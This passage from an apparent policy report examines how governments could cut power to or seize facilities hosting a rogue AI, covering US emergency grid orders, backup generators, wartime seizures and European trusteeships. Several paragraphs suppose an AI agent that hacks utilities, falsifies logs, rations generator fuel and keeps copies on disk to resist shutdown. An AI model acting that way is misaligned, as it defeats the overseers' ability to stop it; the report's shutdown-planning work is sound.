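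The October order had a different cause. PJM expected high demand while many power plants and transmission lines were out of service for planned work. It applied on October 11 and received an order by the next day, effective from October 13 to 16, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions* (2026). Combs (2026) reported in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* that the order allowed PJM to direct large customers to switch to backup power if needed.

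These orders show that federal electricity powers can work quickly. According to the Department of Energy, PJM got its January order on the day it applied. The department also issued its September 1 order on the day of the application, and it took one day in May. But the grid operator already knew what was wrong and asked for a remedy that the statute plainly allows. An official facing a rogue AI would start without either advantage.

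The orders are addressed to the backup generators' owners as well as to PJM, so the department evidently believes that Section 202(c) covers equipment on the customer's side of the electricity meter. That interpretation could be useful if Congress ever let the secretary order such equipment to stop. For now he can order a data center's generators to run, and he exempts those serving hospitals, emergency call centers, air traffic control and other critical needs.

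### Grid security emergencies under Section 215A

Under Section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2015, the energy secretary may order emergency measures to protect or restore the grid's reliability without prior notice or a hearing. The President must first identify a grid security emergency in writing, which can be a malicious electronic act, a physical attack, an electromagnetic pulse or a solar storm that endangers critical electric infrastructure.

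These orders can bind owners, operators and users of critical electric infrastructure, as well as the organizations that set and enforce reliability standards. An order lasts up to 15 days, and the secretary can renew it for up to 15 days at a time if the emergency continues.

Section 215A may be federal officials' best chance of lawfully cutting off a data center's power at short notice. In the white paper's scenario, the agent has broken into electricity companies. If investigators found that it could use this access to cause blackouts, the President might well declare a grid security emergency. The secretary could then argue that disconnecting the agent's data center would protect the grid.

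The argument would be much weaker if the agent were only stealing from hospitals, because Section 215A exists to protect electricity supplies. A data center's owner could also object that software acting on nobody's instructions does not commit a "malicious act." That objection seems weaker than the similar one about a "threat of war" under Section 706, since breaking into an electricity company looks malicious whoever or whatever does it. Officials would still need evidence linking a particular building to a danger to the grid, which would be hard to get if the agent falsified logs.

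### State law and the grid operators

Under federal law, states regulate most electricity service to retail customers, including data centers. In October 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission rejected most of a plan by the grid operator PJM to curtail power to large customers that did not have matching new generation. The commission said the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). PJM was trying to manage a shortage of power plants, a much more ordinary aim for a grid operator than stopping an AI.

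Texas has gone furthest toward making large customers easy to disconnect. A 2025 law requires regulators to set standards under which large power users, including data centers, must be disconnected during grid emergencies, according to Particle.news' *States and Grid Operators Advance Emergency Cutoffs for AI Data Centers*. The law is meant to keep electricity available for other customers. A Texas official who wanted to use it against a rogue AI would have to wait for a shortage or falsely claim there was one.

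The law could still help indirectly. Electricity companies that expect to disconnect particular data centers in a shortage will presumably install the necessary switches and practice using them. If another law allowed a shutdown for AI safety reasons, the companies would not have to work out how to do it during the emergency.

Elsewhere, the US grid operator PJM has proposed making data centers switch to backup generators when electricity supplies run dangerously low, according to Slashdot's *US Grid Operator PJM Proposes Forcing Data Center Off Grid During Emergencies*, which relays a Reuters report. Technology groups and several governors resisted an earlier push to leave some new data centers without guaranteed service in emergencies and asked for incentives instead.

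Electricity companies can already cut off customers by hand when the grid is in danger, and the reliability standard quoted in the Energy Department's orders requires operating plans to provide for this. So the physical ability to disconnect a building is fairly good, even if the white paper's legal conclusion is right. Officials lack a law that lets them use that ability because of what a customer's computers are doing. Colgan and colleagues complain that current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how to stop it, although one proposal in California would involve power companies.

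### Backup generators and private power plants

Cutting a data center off from the grid has little effect at first if it can switch to its own power. Data centers have done this on a large scale in northern Virginia, which has one of the world's greatest concentrations of them.

On July 10, 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of demand suddenly left the grid, according to AI CERTs. Data centers have protective equipment that can disconnect them from the grid after a brief drop in voltage and move them to on-site power. This protects the computers, but the supply of electricity on the grid then exceeds demand, so power plants must quickly reduce their output.

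An even larger drop followed on July 22, 2026, when demand disappeared from the grid within seconds. PJM called it the biggest event of its kind in its history. A fault on a power line in Ashburn, Virginia, had led large data centers to briefly start their backup generators, according to ServerNews' *Сбой в «Аллее дата-центров» привёл к мгновенному отключению 3 ГВт мощностей* (2026). *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) put the loss at 3.8 gigawatts. Earlier accounts gave lower figures, including 3 gigawatts in *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026).

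The white paper cites two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running, probably these two. They are strong evidence that many sites can leave the grid at once without anyone approving each change, but weaker evidence about a deliberate cutoff lasting days, because the generators did not have to run for long during the 2026 interruption.

PJM is considering "ride-through" standards, which would require data centers to tolerate short disturbances without disconnecting from the grid. Such standards would make the grid more stable, but a data center would still have its generators if an electricity company cut it off.

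How long a data center could run without grid power depends mainly on its generator fuel. Suppose it has enough diesel to run everything for 48 hours. An AI that controlled the power software could switch off three quarters of the load and keep only the servers it needed. The same fuel would then last about eight days (48 hours ÷ 0.25), or somewhat less because generators tend to be less efficient at low output. Fuel deliveries could extend that further unless somebody stopped them.

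In October 2026, the Department of Energy estimated that more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation remained available nationwide. Some of it is at factories and other large sites, so the figure does not measure how much computing could survive a cutoff. The department rightly regards this equipment as a reserve that can prevent blackouts during a heat wave, but in an AI emergency it would be an obstacle because it could keep data centers running after they lost grid power.

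Some developers are planning data centers that never connect to the grid, so an electricity company couldn't disconnect them. Amazon is developing a 7.6-gigawatt gas-powered site in West Texas, and Microsoft is working with the oil company Chevron on one of about 2 gigawatts about 30 miles away, according to *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026). xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, installed as many as 35 gas turbines at its Colossus data center, according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

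President Trump and governors including Pennsylvania's Josh Shapiro want AI facilities to buy or generate their own electricity so that voters do not blame them for rising bills, according to Bloomberg Government's *Push to Make US Voters Love AI Gives Them New Cause* (2026). Heatmap's *Bring Your Own Generation Comes With Its Own Risks* lists seven states at various stages of enacting laws that require data centers to bring their own generation. These efforts are unrelated to rogue AI, but a new plant would help a data center survive disconnection if it were wired directly to the data center rather than feeding the public grid.

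A large gas plant normally needs a continuous supply through a pipeline, while a diesel generator can run from a tank beside the building. Closing the pipeline's valve could therefore stop an off-grid, gas-powered data center sooner than an electricity cutoff would stop a grid-connected one with full diesel tanks. Officials would need a law that covered gas supplies, and the pipeline company would need to know which other customers depended on the same line.

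### What electricity controls could still do

The Brown paper argues persuasively that officials can't count on a fast electrical shutdown, but control over electricity can still be useful. Even a slow cutoff limits how long an AI that can't leave the building can keep running, provided that somebody also stops fuel deliveries.

Electricity controls also depend on different people and equipment from most other controls. An agent that has deceived its developer and stolen a cloud provider's credentials may have no access to the local substation. It may also be unable to falsify the electricity company's meter readings, which could show that a supposedly idle building was still drawing a lot of power. This advantage would shrink if the agent had broken into the electricity company, as in the white paper's scenario, or if the site was small and its power use looked unremarkable.

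A data center usually has far fewer electricity supplies than data connections. Engineers trying to isolate a large one might overlook a private fiber-optic line among hundreds, but they are less likely to overlook a high-voltage cable or a row of diesel generators. Cutting power could therefore make up for mistakes in cutting communications. It would be most useful when people at the site were already shutting it down and could stop the generators at the same time.

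Electricity controls might work better if governments prepared them in advance. Governments could require large data centers to have switches that disconnect both the grid supply and the backup power, and that the control software cannot affect. Installing these would be cheaper in a new building than in an old one. Some operators would object that an intruder or a mistaken employee might use the switches too. The objection has some force for data centers that run hospital records or payment systems, where an accidental shutdown could do more harm than most AI incidents so far.

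### The power supply at the example hub

The legal problem is much smaller at the example hub because its lawful operator wants the power off. The company can ask its electricity supplier to disconnect it, as it might before major repairs. The state would need emergency powers only if the supplier refused or the company's contracts with tenants prevented the disconnection. The white paper's pessimistic conclusion about compulsion would apply more directly if a manager held the building and refused to make the request.

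Disconnecting the data center from the grid first would be a bad idea, because the batteries would keep the servers running while the diesel generators started, and the AI would learn that somebody was trying to stop it. It could then start saving fuel for its own servers.

The engineers should start with the backup supply. After isolating the hub from the internet, they could manually disable the generators and close the fuel valves. Others could open the circuit breakers that connect the batteries to the servers. The electricity company could then cut the grid supply. If the controls worked by hand, the shutdown might take less than an hour once everyone was in place, though finding the right people and getting them there could take much longer. The engineers would have to check that the manual controls on the generators and batteries didn't depend on software.

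Tenants would need warning if there was time. A hospital with a second copy of its records elsewhere could switch to it. A hospital without one might ask the engineers to keep a few servers running on a separate power supply, but the engineers would first have to be sure that the AI was not running on those servers.

Turning everything off would also erase data held in the computers' working memory, including evidence of how the AI got in. Investigators might want to copy that memory first, but doing so would give the AI more time to act.

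Copies of the AI saved on the hub's disks would survive the power cut. If engineers restored the power without first removing those copies and replacing the control software, the AI could start again along with everything else.

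## Seizing companies in wartime: the United States from 1917 to 1952

Cutting off a hub's electricity stops all its work, including work that other people depend on. A government that wants that work to continue can instead take possession of the business, which means directing it without taking ownership. Between 1917 and 1952, American presidents took possession of railroads, telephone companies, a large retailer and most of the country's steel mills.

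Taking possession of a company gives the government more control than an order under the Defense Production Act. A company that receives such an order must fill it, but its managers still answer to their own board. Once the government has possession, an official can give instructions about any part of the business, and managers who stay work for that official. Possession also differs from ownership. Justice William Douglas explained in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) that taking an industry permanently would nationalize it, but taking it temporarily would not. The government must pay the owners even if it keeps a plant for only a week.

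### Five takeovers

| Business | Legal basis | From order to takeover | Who was in charge | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads | A 1916 law on transportation in wartime | 2 days (December 26–28, 1917) | Treasury Secretary William McAdoo, through the companies' officers | The owners got the lines back in March 1920 |
| Telephone and telegraph systems | A resolution that Congress passed for the purpose | 9 days (July 22–31, 1918) | Postmaster General Albert Burleson, through the companies' managers | The power lapsed after the war |
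| Montgomery Ward, Chicago | War Labor Disputes Act of 1943 and the President's constitutional powers | 1 to 2 days (April 25–27, 1944) | The Commerce Department | The government left on May 9, 1944 |
| Montgomery Ward, nine locations | The same | 1 day (December 27–28, 1944) | The Army | The government left on October 18, 1945 |
| Steel mills | The President's constitutional powers alone | Same day (April 8, 1952) | The companies' presidents, under the Commerce Secretary | The Supreme Court ruled against the government on June 2, 1952 |

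These times run from the moment the president signed each order. The disputes behind the last three takeovers had already gone on for months, and the telephone takeover could not begin until Congress acted.

President Wilson took over the railroads because they could not handle wartime traffic. A committee of railway executives had tried to coordinate the lines voluntarily. Wilson praised its work, but it had no authority to rearrange charges or compensate railroads that lost money by cooperating, according to the United States Railroad Administration's *Bulletin No. 4 (Revised)* (1919). The takeover gave one official authority over all the lines.

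Wilson's proclamation, as published on govinfo, placed every railroad it covered in McAdoo's legal possession from noon on December 28 "without further act or notice." Boards, officers and employees were to keep working in their companies' names until McAdoo told them otherwise. Shareholders could still receive their regular dividends.

McAdoo's first general order required employees to keep doing their jobs and reporting to the same officers, and to give the usual notice if they wanted to leave. It also required the railroads to share terminals and locomotives regardless of who owned them, and to ignore a customer's choice of route if another was faster. In January 1918, McAdoo put the presidents of three railroads in charge of the eastern, southern and western regions.

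By December 1918, the United States Railroad Administration was reporting that the lines were unusually free of congestion for the season. The claim is plausible because the agency had stopped shippers from loading freight that nobody could unload at its destination, but the agency was praising its own work, and the fighting had ended the month before.

The railroads' owners kept their property while the government ran the lines, although the National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads* describes the takeover as nationalization. Congress promised in 1918 to return the lines within 21 months of a peace treaty. McAdoo thought that was too little time for the government to run them properly and unsuccessfully asked for five years. The lines went back to their owners in March 1920, according to Sunday Magazine's *McAdoo Talks of the Railways*.

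Wilson used nearly the same method for telephones and telegraphs. His proclamation, which the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce reprinted in 1941, let Postmaster General Burleson work through the companies' existing managers and staff. As long as they stayed at work, he did not need to know how to run a telephone exchange.

### Montgomery Ward

Montgomery Ward was a mail-order and department-store company with 78,000 employees. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, detested unions. He refused to renew a contract with the union at the company's central Chicago warehouse or to obey the National War Labor Board, the federal agency that handled wartime labor disputes. The workers went on strike on April 12, 1944.

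In *Executive Order 9438*, Roosevelt (1944) told the Commerce Secretary to take over the Chicago facilities and run them on the labor board's terms. Waxman and Weitzman (2020), in *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure*, recount that officials went to Avery's office the following morning and were later joined by a marshal, eight deputies and almost four dozen soldiers. Avery would not give in, and when he refused to leave his chair on April 27, Attorney General Francis Biddle ordered soldiers to carry him out. A photograph of the removal appeared on front pages across the country.

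Avery could still manage most of the company's affairs by telephone. The American Heritage Center's *Defiance and Consequences* (2018) says the Commerce Department only "nominally" ran the company. The government returned the company on May 9, after the union held an election and employees went back to work. The seizure had also become a political problem. In a Gallup poll, about 60 percent of Americans called it a mistake.

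When another strike broke out that December, the Army took over facilities in Chicago and elsewhere but left Avery at his desk. TIME's *The Army's Here Again* reports that Major General Joseph Byron moved into the office next door. His staff used a pay telephone down the hall for a day while Army technicians installed a switchboard. Company officials refused to hand over the books, so officers searched for them and found them. Avery told reporters he was still running the place, but by the end of the week he had no work to do.

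Byron's method in December let the Army run the business without Avery. It suited the problem much better than the approach in April, when soldiers removed him from the building but he could still give orders. However, TIME clearly enjoyed making fun of Avery, and a week is too short to judge how well the Army ran a retailer.

### Why the takeovers were fast

The government usually kept the people who ran a seized business and changed whom they answered to, so it did not have to find its own train drivers, telephone operators or steelworkers. In one wartime seizure order, President Roosevelt told the Secretary of War to let managers keep their functions "to the maximum degree possible." President Truman's steel order likewise left management in place unless the Commerce Secretary decided otherwise.

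Owners had reasons to cooperate with a seizure. The government promised the railroads roughly their average operating income for the three years before July 1917, so most could expect to do about as well as before. In labor disputes, employees often had even better reasons to cooperate. TIME reports that union members in Detroit gleefully ended a 19-day picket when the Army arrived, because the President had ordered the company to accept the labor board's terms.

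The speed of these takeovers is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a government could start running a business without its staff. Even at Montgomery Ward, where senior managers resisted, thousands of ordinary employees were willing to work. If most railroad employees had walked out in December 1917, McAdoo would still have had legal possession at noon on the 28th, but he could have run very few trains.

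### The steel seizure and the Supreme Court

In 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9. Truman believed a stoppage would endanger American troops. A few hours before the deadline, he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer immediately called on the companies' presidents to act as operating managers for the United States. They obeyed under protest, and the companies sued.

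Truman had a weaker legal basis than Roosevelt. Congress had let the War Labor Disputes Act expire and in 1947 had rejected a proposal to allow seizures in labor emergencies. The Defense Production Act then contained a requisition power, since lapsed, but the government called its procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming." Its lawyers relied instead on the President's constitutional powers and copied much of that argument from their Montgomery Ward briefs, according to Waxman and Weitzman.

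The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three, according to Annenberg Classroom. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the President was trying to make law, which is Congress's job. Congress could have authorized the seizure but had not, and Truman's role as commander in chief did not entitle him to take private property to keep a labor dispute from stopping production.

Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result, but his separate opinion has a more flexible test. He described three situations:

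1. If Congress has authorized the President's action, his power is at its greatest. A seizure under a statute would enjoy "the strongest of presumptions" in its favor.
2. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the President acts in a "zone of twilight." The outcome may depend more on events than on legal theory.
3. If the President acts against Congress's express or implied will, his power is at its "lowest ebb." He can win only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

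Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had already provided other ways to take property, and Truman had used none of them.

Justice Felix Frankfurter, who also voted against Truman, declined to say whether a president could lawfully order a short seizure that ended automatically unless Congress approved it. A president facing an emergency that no statute covers might try an order of that kind.

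### The seizure laws that survive

Congress authorized the seizure of production, transport, communications or storage facilities at least 16 times between 1916 and 1952, by Justice Frankfurter's count. It always limited these powers, and many were temporary. Several of those still in force apply to companies that refuse defense orders.

The broadest of these, a 1948 law titled *Utilization of industry* in the U.S. Code, does not require a war. The President may order articles or materials that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or for the work of the former Atomic Energy Commission. If a company "refuses or fails" to fill the order properly, the President may take immediate possession of its plant, mine or other facility and produce the goods there. The owner receives rent, and willful disobedience is punishable by up to three years in prison. Before placing an order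 worth more than $25 million, the President must wait for 60 days of a congressional session, during which either house may disapprove it.

The U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization* lets the President take factories that refuse to make arms, ammunition or necessary military supplies, but only during a war or when one is imminent. Section 82 of Title 50 gives a similar power over factories that refuse Navy orders for ships or war material.

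The 1916 railroad law also survives in the U.S. Code, as *Control of transportation systems in time of war*. It covers a service, transportation, and the President can use it before anyone has refused an order. The law requires a "time of war," but Truman took over railroads on May 10, 1948, more than two and a half years after the fighting in World War II had ended, according to the Truman Library's *Possession, Control, and Operation of Certain Railroads* (1948). He presumably relied on the 1916 law, which would mean he interpreted "time of war" broadly.

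The factory laws are a poor fit for a service operator such as an internet exchange, which moves data for its members and makes no articles or materials. The government faced a milder version of this problem with Montgomery Ward, because the War Labor Disputes Act covered facilities equipped for "manufacture, production, or mining," and the company mostly sold goods made by others. In *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co* (1945), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois consulted several dictionaries, found none that defined production to include distribution, and rejected the seizure.

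An appeals court reversed that decision, reasoning that production included handling and transporting goods. The Supreme Court then vacated the appeals court's judgment because the government had already returned the property, so neither side won a lasting precedent. Even the broader interpretation concerned goods, so it would be difficult to extend to internet traffic, and the 1948 law would still be limited to military supplies.

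The transportation law looks more promising for a port or a railroad than for an exchange. Congress passed a separate resolution for telephones and telegraphs in 1918, two years after the transportation law. It evidently did not think the older law covered them, except for lines that the railroads used in their own operations. This weakens the argument, which a government lawyer might make, that the law covers a network because it transports data. For an exchange, officials would have to rely on Section 706, which requires a state or threat of war.

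### Whether courts would stop a seizure today

Courts can take weeks to stop a president who seizes a company without authority, as they did in *Youngstown*. The government had held the steel mills for 22 days before a district judge ordered it to stop, and an appeals court suspended that order the same day. The Supreme Court heard the case in mid-May and ruled on June 2, 55 days after the seizure.

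The government ended its April seizure of Montgomery Ward before the judge had ruled. After seizing the company again in December, it asked a court to declare its possession lawful. It lost 30 days later but kept the company for almost nine more months while the case continued. Courts greatly affected how long the government could keep the steel mills, but they did not prevent any of these takeovers from starting.

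A modern court might act faster. Rozenshtein, writing about the Anthropic dispute, thought that judges can sometimes suspend a government order within days. The prospect of losing in court could also weaken a seizure from the start. The government needs the company's managers to cooperate, and they have less reason to help if they expect a judge to reverse the order the next week. A cautious official may not sign the order at all.

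If officials used an unlawful seizure to disconnect an exchange, a ruling even three days later would come too late to prevent the interruption. The ruling could still force them to return the facility and discourage the next president from doing the same.

Jackson's categories suggest how the case would go if a president seized an exchange from a runaway AI without any threat of war. The government would put the seizure in the second category, since Congress was not thinking about AI when it wrote the wire power in 1942. The exchange's owner would put it in the third, because Congress allowed disasters to trigger the radio power but not the wire power. The owner has the better argument, but the judge would also have to consider the damage an injunction might do, and might give the government a few days to finish.

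### Possession of the example hub

Taking possession of the example hub would put its engineers under a federal official but leave the AI in control of the switches. Seizure would be more useful against a human manager who refused to give up the exchange. Officials could copy General Byron by setting up their own communications, finding the records and giving instructions directly to the staff. They would have more trouble if the manager held the only administrator passwords. Byron's officers could search the building for account books, but a search might not find a password the manager had memorized.

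The government might gain most by taking possession of other exchanges and carriers that still work. McAdoo could send freight over another company's tracks without first settling who would lose money. An official in charge of several networks could similarly order the companies to carry the hub's traffic, share spare switches and lend each other engineers. Their staff would still control the equipment and could start soon after the order. The companies could argue about payment later, as the railroads did. Congress did not pass the law setting the railroads' compensation until March 1918, almost three months after the takeover.

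## Trusteeship and nationalization in recent crises

American presidents who seized companies in wartime usually left the shareholders alone and put the managers under government direction. Since 2022, Germany, Britain and the Netherlands have intervened in companies that supply fuel, steel or computer chips, mostly because of what a foreign owner had done or might do. Several of these interventions went further than the American seizures by taking away the owners' voting rights or shares.

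### Votes, management and title

Shareholders own a company and elect its directors, while the directors and managers run it. A state can take over one of these roles without taking the others.

In a trusteeship, a state-appointed manager temporarily exercises the owners' rights. Germany has made the Bundesnetzagentur, its regulator for energy and telecommunications networks, the trustee of two German companies owned by the Russian oil producer Rosneft. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Hinweise zu Rosneft Deutschland GmbH und RN Refining & Marketing GmbH* (2026), the regulator casts the owners' votes, appoints the managing directors and must approve any disposal of the companies' assets. Rosneft still owns the companies but can no longer give them instructions.

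Special administration is a court-supervised regime for insolvent utilities. An ordinary insolvency administrator works mainly for the creditors and may shut down a service that loses money, but a special administrator has to keep it running. When the British energy supplier Bulb ran out of money in November 2021, a court appointed special administrators at the government's request. Bulb's customers, more than a million households, kept their gas and electricity, and a rival supplier took over their accounts in December 2022.

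Nationalization transfers ownership of a business to the state, which then also has the votes and can choose the managers.

| Regime | Who casts the owners' votes | Who manages the business | Who has title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusteeship | A trustee that the state appoints | Managers whom the trustee keeps or chooses | The original owners |
| Special administration | The owners' votes no longer direct the business | An administrator whom a court appoints | The original owners, until a sale |
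| Nationalization | The state | Managers whom the state keeps or chooses | The state |

A trustee gets only the rights that the owner had. Rosneft has 54.17 percent of the refinery at Schwedt, northeast of Berlin, but 24 percent of one in Karlsruhe and 28.57 percent of another in Bavaria, according to OSW's *The indefinite derogation of Rosneft's German assets from US sanctions* (2026). The trusteeship therefore gave German officials a majority of the votes at Schwedt and a minority at the other two.

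### How long the takeovers took

| Company | Trigger | Order | Effective control | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gazprom Germania | March 31, 2022: its Russian owner gives it up | April 4, 2022 | Within days, but not over its gas supply | Germany nationalizes it in November 2022 |
| Uniper | June 2022: Russia cuts gas deliveries | September 21, 2022 | The managers cooperate throughout | Germany becomes the owner in December 2022 |
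| Rosneft's German companies | 2022: business partners pull out | September 16, 2022 | September 21, when the trustee appoints a managing director | The trusteeship becomes indefinite in February 2026 |
| British Steel | March 27, 2025: its owner proposes closing the blast furnaces | April 12, 2025 | Almost immediately | Britain nationalizes it on July 16, 2026 |
| Nexperia | September 2025: signs that its chief executive is moving assets abroad | September 30, 2025 | About a week in Europe, never in China | The fight for control continues in December 2026 |

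Gazprom Germania traded gas and ran large storage sites. When Gazprom, the Russian state gas company, abandoned it, the German government could not be sure who would control it next. Four days later, the economy ministry made the Bundesnetzagentur its trustee. The staff in Germany had little reason to resist and kept working. But in May, Russia imposed sanctions on the company and Gazprom stopped supplying it. The trustee had the contracts, the employees and the storage sites, but had to buy gas elsewhere at much higher prices.

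Uniper, Germany's largest gas importer, had promised gas to its customers at prices it could sustain only while Russia kept delivering. It asked the government for help on July 8, 2022, and the state became its owner more than five months later. The delay did little harm because Uniper's managers wanted the rescue, so the state had nobody to remove, and a state bank lent the company money in the meantime. When the European Commission approved the nationalization, it required Germany to cut its stake to no more than 25 percent plus one share by the end of 2028.

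Germany was better prepared when it put Rosneft's German subsidiaries under trusteeship. Parliament had amended the energy security law in May 2022 to allow trusteeships over important energy companies, and the regulator already had some experience with them. Bundesnetzagentur's *Fiduciary management of Rosneft Deutschland GmbH and RN Refining & Marketing GmbH* explains that business partners were leaving the companies because of their Russian ties, and the government feared some would refuse to provide services essential to the business. A federal court upheld the trusteeship order in March 2023.

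The trusteeship solved that problem only in part. The government had to renew it every six months until February 2026, when it was replaced by an arrangement that lasts as long as the EU sanctions prohibiting business with the companies. Even then, some of the refineries' contractors reportedly would not sign agreements running past April because they feared American sanctions. The United States removed that fear on March 5 by exempting the companies indefinitely, according to OSW. After three and a half years of undisputed legal control as trustee, the Bundesnetzagentur still had to write to banks, suppliers and customers, urging them to deal with the companies as usual.

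OSW thinks Germany would prefer a voluntary sale to nationalization, which might provoke Russian retaliation and claims for compensation. Rosneft sued over the indefinite trusteeship, but the case was on hold by October 2026, according to *Rosneft-Klage gegen PCK-Treuhandverwaltung ausgesetzt* (2026).

The British government had no suitable law when Jingye, the Chinese owner of British Steel, proposed to close the two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe. A blast furnace that goes cold is very hard to restart, and the plant was running short of raw materials. Sixteen days after the proposal was announced, Parliament met on a Saturday and passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act the same day. The act lets ministers tell a steel company how to use its plant and, if the company disobeys, send officials in to do the work. Scunthorpe's employees gave the officials plenty of help because they badly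 wanted the furnaces to stay lit.

Jingye kept its shares for another fifteen months. Parliament had to pass a second law for the transfer, which took effect in the week of its final approval, according to The News International's *UK government nationalizes British Steel, bringing company under public ownership* (2026). An independent evaluation will determine whether Jingye receives any compensation, Kirka (2026) reports in *UK nationalizes Chinese-owned British Steel to protect nation's steelmaking capacity*.

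### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes huge numbers of simple chips for cars and household electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

Factories in Germany and Britain make most of Nexperia's silicon wafers, the discs on which chips are formed. Plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines then cut the wafers into chips, package them and test them. The plant at Dongguan, in southern China, handled about half of Nexperia's volume before the crisis, according to Bloomberg's *Nexperia Says Payment Dispute Led to Supply Break With China* (2025). The head of the Chinese unit put the plant's share at about 70 percent of shipments in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply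 Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order concerning Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act, which no Dutch minister had invoked since 1952. He told parliament in the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025) that he had acted because Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving equipment, money and knowledge to a foreign company that Zhang controlled, and because there were plans to close or shrink the European sites afterwards. Anonymous sources gave a similar account in Bloomberg's *Nexperia Ex-CEO Plan to Move Machines Spurred Dutch Seizure* (2025), describing plans to ship machines out of Germany and Britain and transfer patents to China.

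The order let Karremans block or reverse decisions that might harm the company or Europe's supply of chips, but it did not let him run the company or vote its shares. Under those terms, he was right to insist that it was not a seizure, although news reports often called it one.

A court ordered the change of control. On October 1, several of Nexperia's own directors asked the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which hears disputes about company management, to step in. The law firm CMS says the court granted its first measures that day. By October 7 it had suspended Zhang, appointed an outside director with a decisive vote and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under an independent administrator. The shares still belong to Yuching, a Wingtech subsidiary, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*. Yuching kept control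 of one share so that it could attend shareholders' meetings and receive information.

The result resembled a German trusteeship, although a court set it up and the administrator does not answer to the ministry. The process took about a week, which is fast for a company with 12,500 employees on three continents.

### The Chinese unit's refusal

Karremans kept his order confidential until October 12, when others disclosed it. The secrecy gained little time, because China imposed export controls on Nexperia's Chinese plants on October 4. The plants then needed licenses to deliver chips to customers. Uncertainty and slow licensing caused shortages, and some customers' production lines stopped.

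On October 18 the Chinese unit told its employees to take instructions only from local management, according to Caixin's *Nexperia's China Unit Tells Staff to Ignore Dutch Head Office* (2025). Staff could reject outside orders that the unit's Chinese legal representative had not approved. The unit also said it would keep paying their salaries, according to DealStreetAsia's *Nexperia says Chinese unit operating as usual amid tensions with the Netherlands*. Employees in Dongguan thus faced conflicting demands from the local unit that paid them and a court order from Amsterdam.

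In Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025), headquarters said the Chinese managers then refused to pay for wafers, took the local companies' official seals, opened their own bank accounts and told customers to pay into them. In China a company's seal authenticates its contracts and other documents, so whoever has it can act in the company's name. Headquarters stopped sending wafers directly to Dongguan in late October.

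Nexperia's European and Chinese operations both still worked, but their managers would no longer deal with each other. So several car makers reportedly bought wafers from Nexperia in Europe and shipped them to the Chinese unit themselves, according to Automotive Logistics' *Semiconductor supply chain disruption*.

On November 1 the United States and China eased the export problem by announcing an arrangement for exports to resume. Karremans suspended his order on November 19, after 50 days, citing the licenses China was granting and the continuing protection of the court's measures. Nexperia must still tell him if it moves equipment or knowledge between its sites. Eight days after the suspension, headquarters published an open letter asking the managers of its own Chinese companies to talk (Nexperia, 2025). Headquarters had the right to give those managers orders but could not enforce them.

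### The Dutch and Chinese accounts

In the Dutch account, Zhang was stripping a European company for his own benefit, and its directors and an independent court stopped him. The Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation on February 11, 2026. It found signs that Zhang had changed the company's strategy because of expected sanctions, without consulting colleagues, and had restricted European managers' powers. It also thought that a conflict of interest had been handled carelessly. Karremans argued that without his intervention, Nexperia's wafer production would soon have left Europe.

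In the Chinese account, the Netherlands took Nexperia from its lawful owner, Wingtech, because Wingtech is Chinese. Wingtech says it acted with restraint and kept Nexperia running normally, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). Nexperia's Chinese unit blamed headquarters for the wafer shortage and said it had found new suppliers, according to CCPIT's *Nexperia's China unit pledges stable chip supply despite Dutch headwinds* (2025).

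Wingtech has a real grievance. It paid billions for Nexperia and has not controlled it for more than a year, under measures that are still provisional. Its claim of restraint is harder to accept. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber found that Wingtech's actions had undermined the court's earlier rulings and amounted to an "abuse of law." The Dutch court is not seen as neutral in China, but the separate bank accounts and the instructions to staff are hard to describe as normal operations.

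Courts in the two countries have since issued conflicting orders. Wingtech sued in Dongguan in May 2026, seeking 8 billion yuan and the return of its control over Nexperia. In August the court there froze about 2.1 billion yuan of assets and Nexperia's stakes in its Chinese subsidiaries. On November 11 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to drop two of its claims and stop obstructing Nexperia's business. By Wingtech's account, most violations carry fines of 5 million euros each or per day, up to 300 million euros in total. Wingtech says it will appeal and that the ruling has no effect in China, where anyone who helps breach the Chinese court's orders may be liable.

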